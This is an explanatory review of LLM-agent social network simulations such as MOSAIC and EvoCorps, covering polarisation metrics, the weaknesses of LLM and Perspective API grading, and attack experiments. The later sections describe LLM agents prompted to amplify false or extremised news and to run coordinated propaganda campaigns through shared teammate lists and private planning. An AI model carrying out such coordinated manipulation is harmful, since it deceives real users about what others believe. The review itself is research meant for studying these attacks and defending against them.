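# Online polarisation in simulated networks of language-model users: what malicious amplification of false and extreme news does to emotion and viewpoint

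## How a social network of language-model users is built

A simulated social network of language-model users imitates a platform such as X or Reddit, with a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, controlling every account. The LLM writes the posts and comments and chooses what to like, share or ignore. The usual reasons for building one, given by Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, are that few researchers have access to the companies that run real platforms and that large experiments on a live platform carry risks for its users. To study manipulation, researchers add malicious agents, which are simulated accounts instructed to spread hostility or push others towards extreme views. They have these agents boost false or extreme news, then measure any change in the other accounts' emotional tone and opinions.

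Measuring the effect of malicious agents requires a second run without them, because a simulated network changes over time even when nobody attacks it. How it changes depends on how its builders described the users, what they put in the feed, and how they worded the instructions.

### One time step in MOSAIC

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source platform of the same name, which later work on malicious amplification uses. The platform is built around a map of who follows whom. A database records every user, post, comment and follow, as well as which posts each user has seen. A content manager releases news items into the network, an analytics module tracks how far each one spreads, and an optional fact-checking system can label or remove posts. The users are LLM agents. Their backbone model, the language model that produces their behaviour, was GPT-4o unless the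 researchers used another.

Each agent starts from a persona, a text describing the person the model is to play. Liu and colleagues wrote some personas from the survey answers of 204 real people. They made up others by drawing answers from a bank of 23 multiple-choice questions on matters such as age, education, hobbies and politics. A fixed template or GPT-4o then turned these answers into a paragraph. One persona in Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, for example, describes a married 32-year-old data analyst from California who voted for Joe Biden, loves scientists and journalists, hates the National Rifle Association, and likes wine tasting and podcasts.

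At the start of each time step, the platform releases some news. The program then assembles a recommendation feed for each agent, which is the set of posts the platform selects for that user. By default, MOSAIC's feed contains up to 15 posts from accounts the agent follows and up to 10 from accounts it does not, each with its count of likes, shares and comments. The program also retrieves the agent's memories, which are short notes on what it did earlier, and its reflections, which are summaries the model periodically writes from those notes. It combines the persona, memories, reflections and feed into one prompt, which begins with a line casting the model as a user browsing social media and ends with a list of permitted actions.

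Suppose the agent is Alice, the 31-year-old city dweller in the paper's illustration, and her feed contains a false headline linking COVID-19 vaccines to an outbreak of leprosy. The model returns a short structured list of actions, which might be to like one post, share another and comment on a third in at most 250 characters, or to ignore them all. The platform then updates the counts on the posts, stores Alice's comment and adds a new memory for her, so her actions may change the next agent's prompt. Agents can also write their own posts, follow and unfollow people, and flag content, but Liu and colleagues reduced the list of actions for controlled experiments. When researchers write that an agent read a post or changed its mind, they mean that the model was given text in a prompt and produced text in response.

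The program uses a formula to decide when an agent forgets a memory. Each memory has an importance score, which starts at 0.5 and gains 0.1 for every match with a keyword list, up to 1.0. It also has a decay factor, which starts at 1 and by default loses 0.1 for each day without use. The program multiplies the two and treats the memory as relevant while the product is at least 0.3. An unused memory therefore lasts four days if it matches no keywords and seven if it has the top score. Because the list includes "love", "hate" and "angry", the design makes agents remember emotional exchanges longer than dull ones.

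The feed matters more for anybody who wants to add an attacker. The main text of the paper has a post's visibility changing with engagement, as on a commercial platform. The appendix describes a simpler feed, ordered mainly by recency and by who follows whom, in which likes and shares play no explicit part. Under the simpler feed a hundred fake likes would not lift a post a single place; they could work only through the number that other agents see beside it. (The paper also gives two accounts of the starting network. In one, a few accounts collect most of the followers. In the other, each user follows any other with a probability of 10 per cent.)

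Prompt wording can also introduce an unintended difference between runs. MOSAIC's prompt for runs without fact-checking invites the model to engage with surprising or novel information and to share it. The prompt for runs with third-party fact-checkers lacks that sentence. Comparing the two kinds of run therefore mixes the effect of the fact-checkers with that of the invitation.

### Opinions as numbers

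Simulations of this kind extend a much older method, in which an opinion is a number and an equation moves it. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, survey the family. In the French-DeGroot model, every user replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions, over and over. The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds stubbornness, a number from 0 to 1 for how firmly a person holds to the opinion they started with. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) writes stubbornness as θ, and in words the rule is:

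new opinion = θ × initial opinion + (1 − θ) × average opinion of neighbours

For example, a user might start at 0.2, on a scale where 1.0 is full support, with a stubbornness of 0.5 and a single neighbour at 1.0. The user's new opinion is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6. Reading the same neighbour again leaves it at 0.6, because the formula always uses the original 0.2 rather than the current opinion. A user who averaged their current opinion with the neighbour's would move to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9, and approach 1.0.

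In bounded-confidence models, people take account only of opinions within some distance of their own. With a limit of 0.5, the same user would disregard the neighbour, who is 0.8 away, and stay at 0.2. Even arithmetic this simple lets researchers study homophily, people's tendency to form ties with others like themselves, and the echo chamber, a part of a network where people mostly meet opinions they already hold. Anyone can check every step, and mathematicians have proved where the network ends up for many of these models.

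### What language adds, and what it costs

An equation represents an opinion as a number, so a patient argument for full support and a stream of abuse for full support are both 1.0. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) uses language models because fixed update rules leave out persuasion, emotional tone, and the way a response depends on who is reading. Personas replace the parameters of older models. Michailidis and colleagues note that instead of a number for homophily, an agent gets a sentence telling it that it strongly prefers to connect with like-minded people.

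Some designs keep numerical opinions but have users influence each other through written posts. In the simulation by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, each user has an opinion between −1 and 1. When a user becomes active, the model writes a post of one to three sentences to match that user's opinion. The prompt for each recipient then contains the post, the recipient's own opinion and stubbornness, and a request for a new opinion from 0 to 100. The stubbornness value has the same role as θ, but no equation links it to the new opinion. The prompt only includes a statement that higher stubbornness limits movement. For the user at 0.2 with the neighbour at 1.0, the model might return a small change or a large one, and perhaps a different one on a second try. MOSAIC, as Liu and colleagues describe it, keeps no running opinion score, so measuring its users' opinions requires grading what they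 write.

Using personas therefore means giving up the explicit rule. Michailidis and colleagues point out that a modeller sets the weight of a numerical parameter, whereas the language model infers how much each line of a persona counts. It remains unsettled whether agents follow some regular rule anyway. He and colleagues (2026) ran multi-round dialogues between agents and concluded that their shifts were largely consistent with the Friedkin-Johnsen equation. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that this holds only for some families of models. In others, the agents behaved as if tied to an anchor other than their starting opinion and moved outside the group's initial range of views, which the equation does not allow. That work concerned deliberation rather than social media, but if agents on a simulated platform do the same, a network could reach a position that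 neither its users nor its attackers introduced, and only a run without attackers would reveal this.

Running these simulations also costs money, because every decision requires a call to a language model. A MOSAIC run with 50 agents and 40 steps needs about 2,000 calls if everyone acts at every step. Liu and colleagues spent roughly $940 on commercial models over the whole project. Michailidis and colleagues ran 500 agents for 5,000 steps on three models, but only 200 agents for 2,000 steps on GPT-5.4-mini because of its price. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes a choice between large models, whose costs rise steeply at the scale of a population, and smaller models tuned for the job. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) describes another option, which is to use language models for a few key users and simple rules for everyone else.

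OASIS, a 2024 simulator of Twitter and Reddit, can scale to millions of agents. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, He, Wallis and colleagues (2024) studied an online society of 33,299 chatbots, which formed communities around a common language and, among the English-language bots, around similar content. The experiment that brought malicious amplification to MOSAIC was much smaller. It had 50 ordinary users, meaning users with no assigned goal of influencing anyone, so even a handful of attackers would be a sizeable share of the population.

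### From attackers in equations to attackers in prose

Researchers first studied attackers in equation-based models. Chen and Rácz (2020), in *Network disruption*, let an adversary take over a limited number of users in a Friedkin-Johnsen network and move their opinions to the extremes. Disagreement and polarisation rose considerably even when the adversary chose its targets by crude methods. Tu, Neumann and Gionis (2023), in *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, found that an attacker who knows who is connected to whom does not need to know users' opinions.

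In 2022 Betz built an early opinion model in which GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT, put the agents' opinions into words, according to *Opinion dynamics: Statistical physics and beyond* (2025). In 2023 Park and colleagues filled a small virtual world with LLM agents that had memories and made plans. *TeleTwin* (2026) describes how others soon scaled this idea up to social networks, including in the S³ system, which simulates how information, emotion and attitudes spread.

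In October 2023, Törnberg and colleagues placed 500 agents, modelled on respondents to a US election survey, on three versions of a platform, each with its own feed algorithm. One agent's likes and comments affected what the next agent saw. The simulation covered only about one day because access to GPT-3.5 and computing power were limited. A month later, ten agents in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) exchanged tweets in pairs for 100 steps, while a second model classified each reaction on a five-point scale. The agents drifted towards the scientifically accurate view whatever their persona, and opinions fragmented only when the agents were prompted to favour information that confirmed their beliefs. *Decoding Echo Chambers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 50 agents in networks of different shapes, with a feed that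 recommended neighbours with similar opinions.

The experiments ran mostly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are far less capable than current models. A drift towards consensus in GPT-3.5 is therefore weak evidence about how a 2026 model would behave in the same role.

Simulations of language-model users first included manipulators in 2024, when Touzel and colleagues simulated attempts to sway an election. In 2025, Qiao and colleagues built a simulated botnet to study disinformation. MOSAIC, from the same year, released false news into the network but gave none of its users a malicious goal. In *EvoCorps*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) extended MOSAIC with a stream of real and fake news, used a language model to rewrite some of the real items in a more extreme form, and added malicious agents that preferentially amplify the adversarial sources. The 50 ordinary users ran on two small models,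 GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for 30 time steps. One of the four conditions had no adversary.

In June 2026, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues published attack experiments that used explicit opinion values instead of a news stream. An October study by Michailidis and colleagues had no attackers. They deleted a few partisan sentences from the personas, kept the platform fixed, and compared the networks that formed.

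## Sentiment, toxicity, extremity and polarisation are different quantities

Two of the attack experiments introduced so far reported on polarisation but measured different things. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues calculated how far apart the users' numerical opinions were. Lin and colleagues had no numerical opinions to work with, so they graded the users' comments for tone, hostility and one-sidedness. A network can get worse on one of these measures while holding steady or improving on another, so the claim that an attack increased polarisation can refer to several different changes.

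### Spread and extremity of opinion

Let o stand for a user's opinion on the scale that Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues use, from −1 (fully against) to 1 (fully for). Opinion polarisation is the variance of the users' opinions, a measure of how widely they spread around their average:

P = mean of (o − mean o)²

Opinion extremity, which the paper calls extremization, is the average distance from the neutral point, zero:

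E = mean of |o|

The vertical bars remove the minus sign, so opinions of −0.9 and 0.9 both count as 0.9. A few invented networks show how the two quantities can differ.

| Opinions in the network | P | E |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Everyone at 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half at 0.5, half at −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Six users in eight at 0, one at 1, one at −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half at 1, half at −1 | 1 | 1 |

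When every user is at 0.9, nobody differs from the average, so polarisation is zero even though all of them are close to the limit of the scale. When half the users are at 0.5 and half at −0.5, the average is 0 and each user is 0.5 away from it, so polarisation is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. Extremity and polarisation reach their maximum together only when half the users are at 1 and half at −1.

Suppose half the users in a network start at 0.5 and half at −0.5, and an attacker moves them all to 0.9. Extremity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while polarisation, measured as variance, falls from 0.25 to 0. A researcher who looked only at the variance would see that the users had converged but miss that they had radicalised in one direction.

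Variance has another limitation, shown in the fourth row of the table. A network of two equal camps has the same P as one in which most users are neutral and a couple sit at the poles, though most people would call only the first polarised. E differs between these two networks, but a chart of the whole distribution is generally safer than either number.

### Feelings towards the other side

Affective polarisation concerns how people feel about their political opponents, whatever they think about the issues. The usual instrument is the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks for a rating of a party from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest). Michailidis and colleagues put the question to their agents and calculated, for each one:

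thermometer gap = rating of own party − rating of opposing party

They then averaged the gap within each party. An agent that rates its own party at 80 and the other at 20 has a gap of 60. An agent that answers 60 and 0 has the same gap, although it gives the other party the lowest possible rating. The gap can also shrink because an agent turns against its own party. If hostile news moves the first agent's ratings from 80 and 20 to 50 and 20, its gap halves to 30, although it rates neither party more warmly than before.

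The gap does not necessarily rise or fall with opinion polarisation. If two parties hold positions of 0.1 and −0.1 on a policy, P is only 0.01, yet their members might rate their own side at 90 and the other at 5.

Michailidis and colleagues add two measures. For the trait gap, they ask agents whether members of each party are intelligent, honest and generous, and whether they are hypocritical, selfish and mean. They subtract the share of traits an agent ascribes to the opposing party from the share it ascribes to its own, separately for good and bad traits. An agent that ascribes all three good traits to its own party and one to the other has a positive-trait gap of 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The follow gap is an agent's probability of following someone from its own party minus its probability of following someone from the other. All of these measures require researchers to question the agents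 directly. Lin and colleagues take their outcome measures entirely from comments, so none of them estimates affective polarisation.

### From comments to scores

To measure sentiment, Lin and colleagues send each ordinary user's comment to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and ask it to choose one of five labels. They convert the labels to numbers, average them over all the comments and multiply by 100. They measure viewpoint extremity in the same way, with a different prompt and these labels:

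| Value | Sentiment label | Extremity label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Very Negative | Very Moderate |
| 0.25 | Negative | Moderate |
| 0.5 | Neutral | Neutral |
| 0.75 | Positive | Extreme |
| 1 | Very Positive | Very Extreme |

A set of ten comments with two "Very Negative", four "Negative", three "Neutral" and one "Positive" therefore has a sentiment score of 32.5. The researchers measure toxicity with Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores any piece of text from 0 to 1. They average these scores and multiply by 100, as they do for sentiment.

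A comment can score high on one of these measures and low on the others. If someone writes that their father died in hospital and they still cannot walk past the building, the comment is very negative in tone but neither hostile nor one-sided. A polite comment arguing that every vaccine mandate is illegitimate is extreme but not toxic. Someone who calls a headline "bloody stupid" but adds that the evidence is mixed is being rude while expressing a moderate view.

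The researchers score only posts that attracted more than 50 comments, and the score for a given time step covers every eligible comment written before it. It is a running average over the whole history of the network. If users comment at a steady rate, the last ten steps account for only about a third of the score at step 30, so a sharp late change in mood appears as a gentle one. (Taken literally, the rule leaves no comments to score at step 1, for which the paper nevertheless gives figures.)

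### A scale with "Neutral" in the wrong place

Sentiment runs from negative to positive, so it makes sense to put neutral comments in the middle. Extremity measures only how extreme a viewpoint is, so its natural zero is a comment with nothing extreme in it. Lin and colleagues nevertheless put "Neutral" at 0.5 on both scales, which on the extremity scale is one step above "Moderate".

The prompt's definitions add to the problem because two of them overlap. The prompt describes "Very Moderate" as a balanced, neutral or mild viewpoint and "Neutral" as neither moderate nor extreme. A comment that just thanks somebody for posting an article fits both descriptions, but it scores 0 as "Very Moderate" and 0.5 as "Neutral". A thread made up entirely of "Neutral" comments would have an extremity score of 50, twice that of a thread made up entirely of "Moderate" ones.

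A middling score is therefore very hard to interpret. The experiment's networks finished at roughly 45 both with and without attackers. A thread would score 45 if 60% of its comments were "Moderate" and 40% "Extreme", because 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.45. It would also score 45 if 90% were "Neutral" and 10% "Very Moderate", in which case it might contain no strong opinion at all. A rising score is ambiguous too. Users may have become more extreme, or GPT-4o-mini may have labelled bland comments "Very Moderate" early in the run and "Neutral" later.

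The share of comments under each label would settle the question. Lin and colleagues define two statistics that would help: the variance of the extremity scores and the entropy of the labels (a measure of how evenly the comments are spread over the five levels). However, their results table gives only averages and the variation around them.

Even the variance of these scores would not measure opinion polarisation, because the labels don't record which side a comment takes. If half the users in a thread demand a total ban on something and the other half demand no restrictions at all, every comment is "Very Extreme", so every score is 1 and the variance is 0. On the scale from −1 to 1, the same thread has a P of 1, the highest possible value.

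### Average mood and division between camps

Lin and colleagues group sentiment and toxicity under the name "emotional polarization". The name is misleading because both scores are averages over all users. If half the comments are "Very Positive" and half "Very Negative", sentiment is 50, the same as if every comment were "Neutral". If the whole network mourns the victims of an earthquake, sentiment falls even though nobody disagrees. A fall in the sentiment score shows that comments became gloomier or angrier on average, but not that users split into hostile groups.

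Average toxicity has a similar gap, because it leaves out the target. Swearing among friends and abuse of opponents might raise the average equally, but only the abuse has much to do with polarisation. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) address this problem using posts and replies that people wrote on X during the 2024 US presidential election. They score toxicity with Perspective and classify the political alignment of users and posts with a language model, which they checked against human judgement. They can then distinguish how partisans talk among themselves from how they address the other side. Researchers who run a simulation could easily make the same calculation, because they wrote the personas and have a database of who commented on which post.

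### How good are language models at grading?

Language models seem to score sentiment fairly similarly to people. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026), five recent models scored film reviews that people had already rated. The rank correlation between model and human scores was between 0.87 and 0.95, where 1 means both put the texts in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. For the toxicity of comments on news sites, it was only 0.24 to 0.38. This lower correlation may partly come from the human labels, which recorded how many annotators found a comment toxic, whereas the models judged how toxic it was.

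In their main experiment, Jo and colleagues changed one feature of the rating scale at a time (its length, whether it allowed decimals, or whether it included negative numbers) and kept the text and the rest of the prompt fixed. On average, each change moved a text's score by about a tenth of the full range and put about 20% of texts into a different category (low, middle or high). The share of texts that changed category was 8 to 10% for sentiment and 29 to 40% for toxicity. A detailed marking guide made almost no difference.

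These are changes to single texts, and some would cancel out in an average over hundreds of comments, but one pattern was systematic. When the toxicity scale ran from negative to positive numbers and allowed decimals, the models placed about half of the comments in the top third. On equivalent scales without negative numbers, they placed only 12 to 22% there. The models seem to have treated zero, the middle of the scale, as the absence of toxicity. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend that a scale for a one-ended quantity start at the point where the quantity is absent. They did not test extremity, but it is also one-ended, and the "Neutral" midpoint used by Lin and colleagues could cause the same error.

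Consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy, because a grader with a slant can return the same wrong label every time. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites work in which GPT-4 was more consistent than human annotators on sentiment and political stance, and other work that found a uniform, often left-leaning slant in models' output.

Lin and colleagues respond to concerns about bias by noting that every condition had the same grader, prompts and settings, so comparisons between conditions should be sound even if the absolute scores are off. This holds for an error that is equally common in all conditions, but not for one that depends on something the attack changes. Suppose GPT-4o-mini rates any comment with a swear word one level too negative, which lowers its score by 25 points. If 4% of comments contain swearing without the attackers and 20% do with them, this error lowers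 the average by 1 point without the attackers and 5 points with them, adding 4 points to the apparent effect of the attack.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often such errors change a conclusion, using 37 labelling tasks from published social science. "Hacking" here means reaching a false result through the choice of model or prompt, usually by accident. They drew up 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each statistical test with human labels and then with labels from 18 language models, including GPT-4o-mini.

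Conclusions based on GPT-4o-mini's labels were wrong about 33% of the time, compared with 31% for the larger GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini's labels produced a significant difference in 29% of cases where the human labels showed none, and failed to produce one in 32% of cases where the human labels showed one. Even when GPT-4o-mini's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 49% on average. Mistakes were most frequent near the threshold of statistical significance.

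These percentages do not apply directly to the simulation, which averages five-level scores instead of testing for differences in the share of a category. Still, a large gap between conditions deserves more trust than a small one, and finding no gap does not reliably mean there is no difference, because GPT-4o-mini missed many real differences in these tests. The tests also used reviews, posts and manifestos written by people, whereas other language models wrote the comments in the simulation.

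The obvious remedy would be to have people rate a sample. Baumann and colleagues found that as few as 100 human labels, used alone, kept false positives to around 10%. Lin and colleagues describe a much weaker check for extremity. They compare GPT-4o-mini's label with a predicted label already stored in the data, and count the two as agreeing if they are no more than one level apart. On a five-level scale, two labels picked at random would pass that test 52% of the time.

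### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make people leave the conversation. Researchers often treat a toxicity score as the share of readers who would find the comment toxic. For example, *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten people would find it toxic.

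Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool and reject this reading. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, which is very unlike real discussions. According to the review, a score does not correspond to the severity of a comment, the prevalence of toxicity or agreement among annotators. The simulation's toxicity averages, all below 10, therefore do not mean that fewer than one reader in ten would object. An average of 9 could come from a thread in which every comment scores 0.09, or from one in which a tenth of the comments score 0.9 and the rest zero.

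Perspective also scores each text without its context. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it flagged replies that opposed hate speech and missed hatred that was only implied. In a network under attack, an ordinary user who repeats an insult to condemn it may therefore raise the toxicity score, while a polite insinuation lowers it. In a test on tweets from members of the US Congress, Perspective did poorly against human coding of political incivility. Its best F1 score was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. Incivility is not quite the same as toxicity, so the test mainly shows that researchers should not substitute one for the other.

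Perspective's best-known bias is in how it scores text by or about certain groups of people. In Jigsaw's early evaluations, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and later studies found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs. Scores also vary by language, with one abusive word scoring 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. If attackers steer a conversation towards race or sexuality, some of the rise in toxicity scores may come from the words for those subjects.

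Human ratings are not a neutral standard for correcting this, because they depend on who the raters are and what they know about the writer. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises research by Sap and colleagues, who traced part of the dialect bias to the people who labelled the training data. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its author's likely dialect. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a text was about with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders gave lower ratings for content about Asian people, and higher ones for content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women.

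### The end of Perspective

Perspective still works as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that date nobody will be able to check the simulation's toxicity scores by running the comments through Perspective again. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 existing datasets, so that researchers can at least compare new classifiers with it.

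Measurements were already difficult to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users select an earlier version. When other researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, 49% fewer counted as toxic. Using identical settings in every condition does not protect against such a change if the runs were scored months apart.

The replacements share many of the faults. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released, and according to its documentation it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested toxic-bert, an open model from Unitary, the company behind Detoxify, on 10,000-text samples. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard American English. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind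 it. Other open models let researchers write their own definition of harmful content into the prompt, but then every study's definition is different. A team that repeats the simulation in 2027 will have to choose one of these, and will need to rescore the original comments to compare its toxicity results with the original ones.

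## What adversarial amplification means

Suppose a local newspaper accurately reports that a hospital postponed 40 operations after a flood closed its operating theatres. Someone then rewrites the report as proof that the managers despise their patients, and 50 accounts like, share and comment on the new version until most of the network has seen it. If other users' comments then become more hostile, the cause might be the angry wording, an invented claim, the extra visibility, or the impression that 50 people agree.

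Adversarial amplification is coordinated commenting, liking or sharing that gives chosen content more visibility than ordinary users would give it. The term applies whether the content is true or false, and whether or not the campaign changes anyone's mind. Experiments often combine several tactics and kinds of content. The attack that Lin and colleagues simulated, for example, used both new hostile comments and upvotes, and both false news and exaggerated versions of real news, so their results cannot show which of these mattered.

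### False news and extremised news

False news makes an untrue factual claim. An extremised variant is a real news item that a language model has rewritten to be more extreme, and it can keep every fact of the original. For example, "The hospital postponed 40 operations and its managers should be ashamed" is harsh but contains no false claim. "The managers left 40 patients to die" is false if nobody died. "The managers don't care whether patients live" is harder to classify, because it is phrased as a factual claim but most readers would take it as an insult. A fact-checker could correct the claim about deaths but would find little to correct in the call for shame.

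To isolate the effect of falsehood on a network, researchers must hold emotional tone fixed, which is difficult with real news because falsehood and tone are correlated. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found significantly more anger in fake news than in true news, and more joy in true news. Widely circulated items were also angrier than those that spread less. Comparing false stories with true ones therefore probably also means comparing angrier stories with less angry ones.

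Separating falsehood from tone takes four versions of each story. The table gives invented sentiment scores for a network that receives each version.

| | Calm wording | Outraged wording |
|---|---|---|
| True story | 50 | 38 |
| False story | 48 | 30 |

In the full table, falsehood alone lowers the score by 2 points and outrage alone by 12. Together they lower it by 20, which is 6 points more than the sum of their separate effects. Researchers who tested only the calm true story and the outraged false one would find the 20-point drop and might blame misinformation for it.

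No simulation of a social network seems to have run this comparison. Liu and colleagues found that their agents engaged more with factual news than with false news, even without fact-checking, but they did not vary emotional tone separately. They suspect that training makes the models reluctant to pass on doubtful content. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) reports that when models simulated a reader's emotional reaction to headlines, outside any network, the reactions to false headlines were more negative. The researchers point out that false headlines often contain more alarming language, and that their design cannot separate this from other explanations.

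*Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (2026) already provides the necessary technique. To test fake-news detectors, it used a language model to rewrite articles so that they expressed a chosen emotion but kept their factual content. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the rewrites generally preserved the main claims, but some rewrites may still have altered facts. If a rewrite of the hospital story added a death, for example, it would change the facts as well as the tone. A network experiment would need to check for such changes, perhaps with a method like the one in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025), which measures how much of an article's factual content survives as language models pass it along.

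### Creating content and making it visible

Injection means adding new content to a network, whereas amplification means making existing content more visible. Whoever wrote the outraged version of the hospital story injected it, and the accounts that liked and shared it amplified it. Comments do both on many platforms, because they add new text and count towards a post's popularity. If the fifty accounts had written their abuse under the newspaper's original article, they would have injected hostility while amplifying an accurate report.

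What amplification can achieve depends on the feed. If likes do not affect the order of posts, fake likes can influence other agents only through the like count they see. Such signals seem to affect language models. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that models making group decisions conformed more to a speaker when other agents endorsed that speaker.

An experiment can test injection and amplification separately. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), each agent receives a feed of 40 posts at each of 20 time steps. In separate conditions, the researchers inject news posts in one of two amounts, move existing news posts higher up the feed, or change who the posts come from. They compare each condition with an unmodified feed. They aim to increase engagement with news, but the same design would work with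 hostile posts.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) provides some evidence on what happens when ordinary users pass on an attacker's message. In the study, designated persuaders argued about a policy for ten rounds in networks of 18 to 42 agents. After each round, the researchers measured each non-persuader's support for the policy on a scale from 0 to 1. They also counted how often that agent had seen a persuader's post directly, and how often it had seen the same position in another agent's repost, quote or rewording.

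When two persuaders competed, each additional direct exposure to a post was associated with a shift of 0.0025 to 0.0069 towards the persuader who wrote it, depending on the side and the backbone model. Relayed posts were usually associated with much smaller shifts, which were close to zero for the persuader who supported the policy. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, relayed posts against the policy had about as strong an association (0.0053) as direct ones (0.0050). With a single persuader, neither kind of exposure consistently predicted a change of view. These are correlations, and relaying agents could add their own words, so the results do not isolate the effect of visibility.

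### One loud account and a coordinated group

Fifty accounts that post once each give the impression that many people agree, which one account posting fifty times does not. The accounts are coordinated if they follow a common plan or adjust to each other's actions. According to *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), coordinated campaigns give a false impression of what most people think, which can make those who believe they are in the minority withdraw. Investigators therefore look for accounts that act together rather than for suspicious content.

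Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, examined how much organisation a group of agents needs before it behaves like a coordinated campaign. They simulated an information operation, an organised attempt to manipulate public opinion, on an X-like network of 50 agents. Ten agents were operators and 40 were ordinary users, according to Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*. The operators had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. Half of the ordinary users shared the campaign's political views and half held opposing ones. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B for 50 time steps, and the researchers ran each condition ten times.

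In the "goal only" condition, the operators' prompts stated the campaign's goal but did not identify the other operators. In the "goal and teammates" condition, the prompts also named the other operators. The "joint planning" condition added a private discussion every five steps, in which the operators reviewed how their posts had performed and each made three recommendations. A separate agent then compiled the five most popular recommendations into a shared strategy.

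| Measure | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of links among operators | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reciprocity of those links | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Operators' re-shares that went to fellow operators | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Similarity of operators' posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
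| Re-shares by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Density is the share of possible links between operators that they formed by commenting on or re-sharing each other's posts, and reciprocity is how far those links ran both ways. On these measures, operators who knew their teammates scored at least as high as those who planned together. But joint planning raised the overlap in re-shared posts by 0.08, compared with 0.03 for naming teammates, and raised the similarity of posts by 0.05, compared with 0.01. Orlando and colleagues therefore overgeneralise when they conclude that simply revealing who shares a goal can produce nearly as much coordination as explicit deliberation. The pattern was the same in a larger simulation with 100 operators among 500 agents, where density was 0.028, 0.044 and 0.048 in the three conditions and the overlap was 0.28, 0.32 and 0.40.

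The word "simply" is also misleading. The prompt that named the teammates required the operators to coordinate with them, so the improvement could come from the names, the requirement or both. A condition with the names but no requirement would settle this.

The "goal only" operators did not know who their teammates were, yet their re-shares overlapped far more than those of ordinary users (0.27 against 0.11), and their posts were more alike (0.86 against 0.63). In the hospital example, fifty people who were furious with the hospital for their own reasons might show similar patterns. Such similarities are therefore a reason to investigate a group of accounts, but they do not prove that anybody directed them.

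Better-organised operators also reached more people. Ordinary users re-shared their posts more often but commented about as much as before. The average cascade (a post plus the re-shares and replies that follow) contained 3.74 posts when operators shared only a goal, 4.22 when they knew who their teammates were, and 4.37 when they planned together. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that in the worst case such attacks could change people's beliefs. The experiment did not measure ordinary users' opinions, so it does not show whether the extra reach changed them.

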